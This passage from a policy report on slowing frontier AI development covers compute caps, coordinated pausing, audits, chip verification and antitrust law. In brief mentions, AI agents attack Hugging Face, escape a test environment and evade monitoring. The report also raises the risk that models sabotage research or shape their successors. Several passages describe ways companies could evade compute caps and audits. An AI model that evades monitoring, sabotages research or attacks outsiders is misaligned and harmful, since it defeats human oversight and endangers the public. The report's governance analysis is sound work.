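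| Limit on automated AI research | A set date | Keep capability research below a share of compute, or use only older models for it | A government, with outside auditors | Relabel research, or do it on hidden or rented chips |
| Waiting period | A company finishes training a much more capable model | Keep the model out of research, or off the market, for a set time | A government agency | Make many small improvements, none of which counts as a big step |

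In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks a lasting system would combine limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress they may make at a time. Leicht also expects politicians to try to slow AI soon, and if nobody has worked out a good method by then, they may simply shut down a lab or ban new models.

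### Capability checkpoints

OpenAI proposed a series of checkpoints on November 30, building on an essay that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Pachocki wanted developers to agree on shared measures of AI progress and on how much their monitoring of models must improve before they cross each threshold. OpenAI would make monitoring the main condition for passing the first threshold because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

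The company would judge capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. Developers track this kind of accuracy during training, so they could see when a model was nearing a threshold and stop before it crossed.

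Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that Pachocki himself considers it hard to compare between labs. OpenAI decided to publish its own figures, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code. The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that ignored it. Dario Amodei welcomed the measure but wants the law to determine when work must stop.

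The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests that companies that reach a threshold could move staff and compute away from the riskiest automated research and into serving customers, making models safer or strengthening society's defenses. It hopes that specific thresholds could bring together people who disagree about the danger. Someone who doubts that automated research will speed up progress much gives up little by accepting such a rule, because they expect no company will ever reach the threshold.

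A checkpoint could also depend on an estimate of risk. The AI Futures Project considers this the best system in principle, and gives the example of a limit of 1 percent per month on the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. A company that stayed exactly at that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11 percent (1 − 0.99¹²). The group concedes that such estimates are subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them.

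Companies could manipulate the estimates too. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He points out that even Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and kept a separate one as its real policy.

### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes how a failed safety test at one company could stop work at all the others as well. Felstead (2025) sets out the five steps of their scheme in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

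1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop the same kinds of work.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

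Suppose one company's new model turns out to give novices real help with biological weapons. Under its own safety framework, the company would have to stop alone while its rivals caught up. Under coordinated pausing, rivals with similar models stop too, so the company loses less by reporting the result honestly. But those rivals have to stop because of a failure in someone else's model. They will be tempted to argue that their own models are not similar, so someone they all trust has to settle that question quickly.

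Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the first and weakest, companies promise nothing, and only public pressure makes them stop. In the second, companies sign a contract with one another to hire an outside tester, report failures, and pause. In the third, each company signs a separate agreement with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause if any model fails. The fourth and strongest is a legal duty to pause. The contract between companies carries considerable antitrust risk, while a legal duty carries none.

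The shared auditor would also let companies keep their test results from competitors. But a false alarm from the auditor could stop the whole industry, and if it missed a danger, every company would be free to continue.

Companies have tried only a small part of what these proposals describe. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Felstead notes that they tested only publicly available models, so any danger they found would have been in a model people could already use. Neither company promised to stop work if the other's model failed.

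### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can also promise to slow down if its rivals do. In a trust dilemma, such a promise may be enough, but no company will slow down if each waits for the others to go first. The companies could avoid this by having all their promises take effect together, for example on the day the last of five named companies signs. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement would also need penalties.

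OpenAI's 2018 Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It says a typical trigger for the promise might be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

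Felstead points out that the Charter does not define which projects qualify or how close they must be, so OpenAI can always decide that none qualifies. According to the Institute for Progress, leaders at both OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. The two companies were still competing in December 2026.

Some safety frameworks contain the opposite kind of condition. 80,000 Hours sums up OpenAI's clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well," but the April 2025 version is stricter. Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that a rival's release has changed the risks and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

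Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework states that the company's adoption of its protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic's 2024 policy let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic promises a delay if it leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

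Each company has a reason for such a clause, since its own caution may prevent little harm once a rival has released something equally dangerous. But if one careless release leads a second company to relax its rules, a third can cite both as a reason to relax its own. A false rumor about a competitor could have the same effect, so companies need reliable information about one another even without an agreement to slow down.

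### What a cap on training compute would catch

Compute is easier to measure than danger, so a cap might, for example, forbid training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which California's frontier AI law covers a model.

Take a data center with 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 percent of that speed:

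100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

The site performs about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations per day, so it reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days and 10²⁷ in about 289 days.

A monitor could learn much about this site without going inside. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the site draws about 140 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment and detect the heat, the electricity supplier knows how much power the site uses, and sales records may show how many chips the company bought. Even at full speed, the chips would take 116 days to perform 10²⁷ operations, so the monitor could be confident that nobody had used that much computation to train a model there in the site's first three months.

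A cap of 10²⁶ would be much harder to check from outside, because the chips could reach it in 12 days at full speed. Total power use would not show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. More detailed power readings might help, since a large training run tends to keep thousands of chips working in step for weeks, while customer use changes with the time of day.

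The company could also divide the run among ten sites with 10,000 chips each. If the connections between the sites were fast enough, the run would still take about 29 days, but each site would perform only 10²⁵ operations. The monitor therefore has to add up all the company's chips, including rented ones.

Even a company that obeyed the cap could keep improving its models.

- **Later training.** Suppose the company stops pretraining at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then spends the same amount on reinforcement learning. This takes another 26 days and doubles the total, but a cap on pretraining alone would miss it. California's law counts later training toward its threshold, and a cap could do the same.
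- **Running a model longer.** A finished model can often solve harder problems if it has more time to reason or if many copies work together. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and a training cap would not have limited their number.
- **Better algorithms.** Suppose researchers triple each year what a model can learn from a given amount of compute. After two years, a run of 10²⁶ operations produces a model as good as one that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ at the start. The company has obeyed the cap and still gained nearly as much as it would have by training with ten times the compute.

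The last gap, research on improvements other than compute, could be the largest. The talk *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* includes a guess that such improvements, including better algorithms and data, drove about half of AI progress over the previous five years. Lifland (2026) adds in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that if companies delay training but continue this research, unused improvements accumulate. Progress could then jump when training resumes, and China or other rivals could steal the improvements in the meantime.

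### Limits on automated AI research

A limit that slows software progress has to cover experiments as well as large training runs. The AI Futures Project suggests, for example, that companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and results from the 25 percent, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety. A company would have little reason to hide capability research in the safety share if its rivals could read it.

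*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates a less drastic change, in which capability work falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute and the share used to serve customers rises from about a fifth to about half. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate on the AI Futures Project's blog that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement) by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to establish more durable rules.

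Such a cap slows a company's progress less than the percentages imply. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before. A company that gives up half its compute therefore falls behind by only part of a step. This makes the cap easier to accept, but it also means only a deep cut would slow progress much.

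Leicht says limits on inputs seem fairly easy to game. They are popular partly because they suit some companies. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might shift compute from research to running models, and Leicht remarks that cynics see Meta as better at distributing mediocre products than at making breakthroughs.

The AI Futures Project suggests barring models from research until at least nine months after they finish training. This would slow recursive self-improvement and delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own aims.

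Regulators could also require human approval before an AI system improves itself or another system. But *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that the criteria for meaningful approval are still unclear. For example, if agents propose 1,000 experiments a day, one person spending ten seconds on each could approve them all in under three hours but would understand very few of them. The paper recommends that developers continue to understand the safety-relevant details of the work they automate, and that they use tools to detect serious misuse of compute by internal agents.

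### Common waiting periods

Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, a shorter version of the nine-month rule that would cover only models much more capable than earlier ones. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the responsible agency could extend the wait. That would help if the new model behaved strangely and researchers needed more time to study it.

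The rule's effect depends on how it defines a much more capable model. If the threshold is a 10 percent improvement on some test, a company could make three improvements of 9 percent each and gain nearly 30 percent without ever having to wait. The agency could prevent this by measuring progress from the last model that completed a wait. Companies could also use a rival's newest public model for research while their own was waiting, so the rule would have to cover outside models too.

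A shared waiting period before public release would be much easier to check. It would give companies and governments more time for testing, and no company would lose customers to a rival that skipped the wait. But like other kinds of release pacing, it would let development continue, so ChinaTalk does not count it as pacing.

### Reports of compute use

Outsiders can't check most of these limits without knowing what a company does with its chips. This is true even of a rule about safeguards, since a company could switch them off on chips that nobody is watching. Lifland therefore proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the company uses its declared chips as it claims and has no undeclared ones.

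In the system Dean and Larsen describe, the company would log every job, recording which chips ran it, for how long, who started it, and what code or model it involved. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to separate capability work from other work. Work that improves both capability and safety would count as capability work. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an auditor would check them.

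Each report would also describe about 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capability work. The company would draw them at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. A project that used 10 percent of the compute used for such projects would have a 96 percent chance of being chosen at least once in 30 draws, but a project that used 1 percent would have only a 26 percent chance. A company could therefore still hide research by dividing it into small projects.

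Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method would fail against a company with strong reasons to cheat. They think additional checks could keep the error to about 6 percent of total compute, which would still let a company that reported 15 percent for capability research use 21 percent. They worry most about two loopholes, compute outside the company and mislabeled research. Neither requires an executive to lie. Researchers under pressure may, for example, classify every borderline project in the company's favor.

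The penalty for a false report matters as much as the audit. Dean and Larsen would start by including the figures in the safety framework that California law requires, then move them to financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real liability. That liability would give a chief executive who signs the report good reason to check that it is true.

American companies could start by using their existing records to show that they are keeping to a limit. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require these companies to pace development, with little setup time. The Institute for Progress thinks enforcement within one country may be feasible without new technology, because the government can threaten legal action. Amodei's proposed embedded evaluators could read a company's logs and question its staff, but they would still need outside evidence,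 such as chip sales records, to rule out a secret data center.

### Inspecting data centers and chips

Two governments that distrust each other cannot rely on lawsuits or company records. The Institute for Progress describes several technical methods they could use instead, but none of the tools for checking how chips are used is mature.

| Method | Status in late 2026 | What it could show | What it could miss |
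|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, heat sensing and chip sales records | Available now | Where large data centers are and roughly how many chips they hold | What the chips are doing |
| Power meters inside data centers | Research | Whether chips are probably training or serving customers | Training disguised as customer use |
| Checks built into chips | Early versions on sale, but not robust enough | How someone is using a chip | Tampering, and chips without the feature |
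| Re-running samples of past work | Research | Whether the declared work took place | Work on undeclared chips |
| AI inspectors | Research | Whether a company broke the rules, without revealing its secrets | Anything the inspector overlooks |
| Chips that cannot practically train new models | Proposal | No inspection of each job, since the chip itself is the limit | Training on chips already in use |

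Nvidia already sells chips with a feature called Confidential Computing, which helps customers keep data private on machines that someone else operates. Before rival governments could rely on the feature for inspections, it would have to withstand tampering by the chip's owner, who may be trying to cheat and can take the machine apart.

An auditor would check a data center's past work by automatically re-running a small sample of its jobs and comparing the results. If they did not match, the company might have used its chips for something else. The method has to do this without exposing the company's code or its customers' data. An AI inspector would instead read the confidential information, report only whether the company had kept the agreement, and then have its memory erased. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and the companies best able to build one are among those it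 would inspect.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed partly replacing inspection with a change to the chips. During a pause of perhaps ten years, manufacturers would make only chips that can run existing models but can't train new frontier ones. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the new chips would restrict certain operations that training requires. They could also block unapproved models from running.

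The plan is more plausible because a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. But it would not remove the training chips already in data centers, and users could still run existing models for longer or use them to look for better algorithms. It would also stop large training runs for years instead of slowing them down.

The Institute for Progress warns that, with today's verification tools, a reliable international agreement would probably require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centers. An agreement to pace AI development could then amount to a pause. If governments could verify how individual chips were being used, they could restrict only the most dangerous research.

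Developing these tools will take people and money. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a rack of them can cost more than $3 million. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI and the industry to lead a consortium that pays for test equipment and builds a data center whose work outsiders can verify. It also wants the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to run a program like Project Vela, which developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests.

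The consortium would also hold a competition. Teams would sign mock agreements about how to use their chips, and could win prizes for violating the agreements undetected or proving that another team had cheated. Each team's cluster would use less than one megawatt, which is roughly the power drawn by 700 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. The data center in the earlier example is about 140 times larger, so a method that worked in the competition would need another test at full scale.

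## Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

Even if companies could verify a joint limit, agreeing to one might be illegal. In the United States, competitors who agree to produce less usually break antitrust law, and the Supreme Court has rejected safety as a defense. Companies are much freer to share safety research or slow down alone. In September 2026, Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver, which current and former antitrust officials called suspicious or unnecessary. By early December, there was no public report of any AI company asking the Justice Department to review a specific plan.

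### What Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes every agreement "in restraint of trade" illegal. Taken literally, this would ban most contracts, since selling a house to one person keeps it from everyone else. Courts therefore apply it only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two main ways.

Courts condemn some agreements outright, without asking whether they harmed anyone. These agreements, which lawyers call illegal per se, include those between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output. If the only two bakeries in a town each promised to bake no more than 100 loaves a day, bread would become scarce and its price would rise. A court would not let the bakeries argue that the new price was fair.

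Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If the bakeries shared a delivery van, a court would ask whether this made bread cheaper or helped them coordinate prices. Companies usually lose under the first test and win under the second, so the outcome often depends on which test the court applies.

Both tests require an agreement. A company that delays a training run on its own, as Anthropic did in November, does not violate Section 1, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. Felstead applies this distinction to OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing with a safer project, but it would need that project's consent to start helping it, and the arrangement could then become an illegal agreement to limit output.

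An executive who publicly offers to slow down if rivals do the same takes more legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. It did so in 2010, after the chairman of the truck rental company U-Haul used an investor call to encourage a competitor to raise prices.

The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, and a conviction can mean a fine of $100 million for a company and ten years in prison for an executive. Private plaintiffs who win normally collect three times their losses.

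### Why safety is a weak defense

An agreement to train less capable models, or to release them later, resembles the bakeries' promise. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, quoted by Clubic, says competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated purpose. He thinks the AI companies put themselves in a difficult position by calling for a slowdown, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols that happened to delay some releases.

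The main precedent on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a 1978 Supreme Court case. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would encourage cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. Without deciding whether this was true, the Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, so competitors could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

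The case for joint pacing is similar. Frontier companies say that competition pushes them to move faster than their safety work allows, just as the engineers said it would push them to cut corners. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes one antitrust expert who thinks the 1978 decision arguably bars courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. If so, an agreement whose only benefit was safety could not be justified even under the more lenient test.

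The companies would do better to present safety as a benefit to competition. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output. An accident could shut down much of the industry for years, so customers might get more from AI in the long run if companies accepted a short delay. But a court would need evidence that an accident was likely, that the delay would prevent it, and that no company would have taken the same care alone. Experts disagree widely about how likely an accident is.

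Courts can also decline to condemn an output limit outright if the industry could not work without some agreement between competitors, or if judges have little experience with that kind of arrangement. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on rules before they can play each other. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court therefore applied the more lenient test to a plan that limited how many college football games appeared on television, but it still found the plan illegal.

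### Slowing together and sharing research

Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to slow capability development collectively with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timeline. The table shows how each would probably fare under antitrust law.

| | Slowing development together | Sharing safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Example of the promise | No company trains a more capable model before July | Companies exchange test methods, results and fixes |
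| What each company still decides alone | Its prices and customers | Also what to train and when to release it |
| Likely legal test | Outright condemnation, or a weighing in which safety may not count | Weighing of benefits and harm |
| Best defense | An accident would leave customers with less AI | Models improve and companies avoid duplicating work |
| Main danger | A court sees a cartel | Talks turn to release dates and prices |
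| Likely result | Illegal, unless a law requires or permits it | Legal |

A delay is easier to defend when it is a side effect of useful joint work. Suppose three companies develop a test for whether a model can help design a pathogen, and each promises to run it before any major launch. If the test takes two weeks, it will delay some models. Under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, a court can accept such a restriction if it is secondary to a legitimate project and reasonably necessary for it. The companies would have a much weaker case if they first agreed to release nothing for six months and then looked for joint research to do during that time.

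Joint standards also create a risk that companies will agree not to exceed them. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they cooperated on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. An agreement on AI safety would therefore have to set a minimum and leave each company free to be more careful.

The hardest case is the shared auditor described in *Coordinated Pausing*. Each company signs an agreement only with the auditor, but one company's failed test reduces another's output. Felstead thinks a court could treat this as a coordinated limit on output, though an independent auditor and objective tests would strengthen the argument that the court should weigh the benefits against the harm.

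A law requiring companies to pause avoids the antitrust problem, because companies that obey it are not conspiring. Informal government approval offers much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support prices, and the Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity. The White House Accord likewise might not protect its signatories if they used it to agree on delays, because a president's signature on a voluntary pledge does not change the Sherman Act.

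### What existing law offers

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 is the closest thing to an existing antitrust safe harbor, a legal rule or official assurance that a defined kind of cooperation between competitors will not be punished. It requires courts to judge joint research contracts by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their project can also avoid triple damages. If customers proved losses of $1 billion, the companies would pay $1 billion instead of $3 billion.

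The act covers testing and the exchange of research results, so it would probably protect companies that designed safety tests together. But it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or provision of a member's products. It therefore would not protect a joint delay of releases, and Felstead thinks it may not protect a pause in development either. The act also excludes exchanges of price, cost and sales information that the project does not need.

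Companies can instead ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026) says the department issued more than 150 of these letters between 1991 and 2021, let the program lapse, and revived it on July 8, 2026. A company must disclose all relevant data about its plan. The department used to answer within three to six months but is now short of staff, and it can decline to give an opinion.

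That is slow for an industry whose leading companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic's six-week training delay would be over before a typical answer arrived. But the government can act faster when it wants to. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the antitrust agencies promised to answer requests about joint health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

A favorable letter also doesn't bind courts or other plaintiffs, and a dispute may continue after a federal decision. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) describes one that did. The Justice Department settled its monopoly case against the ticket seller Live Nation, but a group of states continued the case and won a jury verdict in April.

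In a 2014 joint statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress added a legal exemption for such exchanges in 2015. OpenAI could therefore tell Anthropic which weakness its agents had used to escape a test environment. But the 2014 statement does not settle whether the two companies could discuss when to launch their next models, as a law-firm analysis on Mondaq points out.

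Until December 2024, companies could also consult the government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors, published in 2000. The guidelines described "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally not challenge a project. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20 percent or less, and another covered research on which at least three other independent groups were working. The largest AI companies would rarely have qualified if they acted together, but the guidelines explained how officials would analyze projects outside these zones.

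The Biden administration withdrew the guidelines shortly before leaving office. The agencies began consulting on new ones in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May, but had issued no replacement by July, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November. The Justice Department published a memo on AI on December 3, but it concerns how prosecutors will judge companies' internal compliance programs. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) mentions no assurance about cooperation between competitors.

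### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

Frontier companies were cooperating before anyone offered them an antitrust exemption. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, did not object to the project. He said his team monitored such matters but was open to "creative solutions".

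Congress had also considered the question before Amodei's essay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill.

In his September 12 essay, Amodei wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been discussing AI risks with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that the companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety. The two positions are compatible if Lehane meant sharing safety work and Amodei also had a joint slowdown in mind.

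FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded the same day as Lehane. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while lobbying for regulation. He thought they wanted barriers against new competitors, and he has also said that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging". Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and said that President Trump would decide AI policy, but the FTC is one of the two agencies that would investigate a joint slowdown.

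Stanley Woodward, the third-ranking official at the Justice Department and head of its antitrust work, was more welcoming. On September 17 he said that any frontier company with a concern "would get a meeting", but that none had asked for one. Nylen (2026) also reports in *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* that the administration was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover threats from AI.

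By October 7, the companies had gone on to approach both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This goes well beyond the "safety conversations" in Amodei's essay and gives critics more reason for suspicion.

Democratic antitrust officials were no more sympathetic than Ferguson. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said that existing laws covered dangerous and defective products and that AI was not exempt. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division in the same period, argued that companies could make their products safe without coordinating, and that antitrust law did not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety anyway.

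Kanter's first point is strongest when the customer bears the risk. Buyers will avoid a model that deletes their files, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix it. But the July attack hit Hugging Face, which had not chosen to use the agents that broke into its systems. A company that makes its models less likely to attack outsiders may attract few extra customers, so competition alone may give it too little reason to slow down.

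David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and described the request for an antitrust waiver as election-season manipulation and a pretext for a cartel. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, objected to rules "written by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Some lawmakers also feared that a waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

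The Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel in November whether a joint slowdown needed special legal protection. Most of the experts opposed an exemption, and only one of those quoted was open to it. Most wanted guidance from the agencies, and several recommended business review letters. One expert warned that industries had long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the government should regulate AI development directly, because the companies had already shown that their own incentives did not keep the public safe.

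### The case for reform and the case against

Felstead accepts that most safety cooperation is probably legal already and would survive if a court weighed its benefits against its harms. The case for reform is that companies may avoid cooperating anyway. An investigation into possible collusion can last for years, require millions of pages of documents and put executives under questioning, even if officials find no wrongdoing. A company can avoid this by not sharing its safety research.

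Felstead suggests several remedies.

- **Amending the 1993 act.** Congress could allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability. The process would have to be transparent, have a time limit and be open to review.
- **Exempting information about AI risks.** The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill modeled on the 2015 cybersecurity exemption. It would let companies exchange information and assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models, while the government could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.
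- **Issuing new guidelines.** The agencies could add a safe harbor for joint safety research without waiting for Congress, though a later administration could withdraw it and private plaintiffs could still sue.

Only the first of these clearly covers a slowdown. The draft bill would let one company warn another that a model had learned to evade monitoring, but an agreement that both would stop training until they had fixed the problem might go beyond "information or assistance". Lawmakers who want to let companies coordinate their pace would have to say so explicitly, and critics object most to allowing that coordination.

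Critics argue that an exemption would let the companies with the most to lose write the rules for everyone else. AI Central points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. For example, the leaders could require a test that takes 50 specialists to run, which would cost them little but keep a small company off the market. Ownership links add to the concern, because Google's parent company competes with Anthropic and is also a major investor in it. Critics have made similar objections to Project Glasswing.

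Some critics also doubt that the companies need new protection. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, is less hostile but agrees that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

The critics are persuasive about shared research, which existing law mostly allows. They are less persuasive about a joint slowdown, because permission to cooperate on safety does not settle whether companies may delay a training run together. Direct regulation would solve that problem without trusting the companies to restrain themselves, but the Trump administration has rejected it. A safe harbor would address much of the concern about a cartel if it covered only fixed-term pauses that a public authority had approved after hearing from smaller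 competitors.

### How far the law is the obstacle

Antitrust law cannot explain why a company has not slowed down on its own, or why companies have not shared more safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and in December 2026 they issued a joint statement on weaknesses in cryptography. Uncertainty about the law may have made such projects rarer or more cautious, but it did not prevent them.

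For a binding agreement to slow down, however, the obstacle is mostly the law itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company needs to know that a rival that cheats will be penalized. Companies cannot arrange this by contract, because courts do not enforce illegal agreements and a company that sued a cheating rival would be admitting to a cartel. Clearer guidance would not change that. Congress would have to permit the agreement, or the government would have to impose the limit.

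Uncertainty matters most in a trust dilemma, where companies may need only reliable information about one another. The most useful facts for pacing are when a rival will start its next training run and how much compute it uses for capability research. Antitrust officials are especially wary of competitors exchanging such plans, since companies can use them to coordinate without a formal agreement. An auditor could reduce the risk by publishing figures on past compute use instead of passing future plans privately between rivals.

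A business review letter could answer that kind of specific question. Companies have reasons not to ask, since a refusal would be embarrassing and the department normally publishes the request with its reply. A request could also be pending without the public knowing. But Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation well before its 2026 appeal for a waiver, and the letter program has been open since July. The companies could submit two plans, one for an auditor who publishes compute figures and one for a short pause after a failed safety test, and learn which the department would challenge.

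## Frontier AI laws shaped by companies and researchers

A law that made every frontier company slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, but the United States has no such law. California came closest in 2024 with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The state laws that followed make companies disclose how they manage severe risks, but do not let officials stop a training run or a release. In November 2026, Dario Amodei asked Congress to give the government that power. About six weeks earlier, a leaked draft bill from his company would have made a dangerous model hard to block.

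### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill's sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The developer could not release the model, or use it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

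OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, with OpenAI arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, including the removal of penalties for companies whose models had not yet caused harm. Legislators accepted many of these changes, and Amodei then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 current and former employees of frontier companies urged Newsom to sign it, some of them against their employers' position.

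Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. But a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. So the threshold probably mattered less to him than what the vetoed bill required of companies above it.

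### From the working group to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that a group of experts would advise the state. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment. Their June 2025 report took no position on any bill. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check those disclosures, and that the state collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers. The report cited tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about the harm from smoking.

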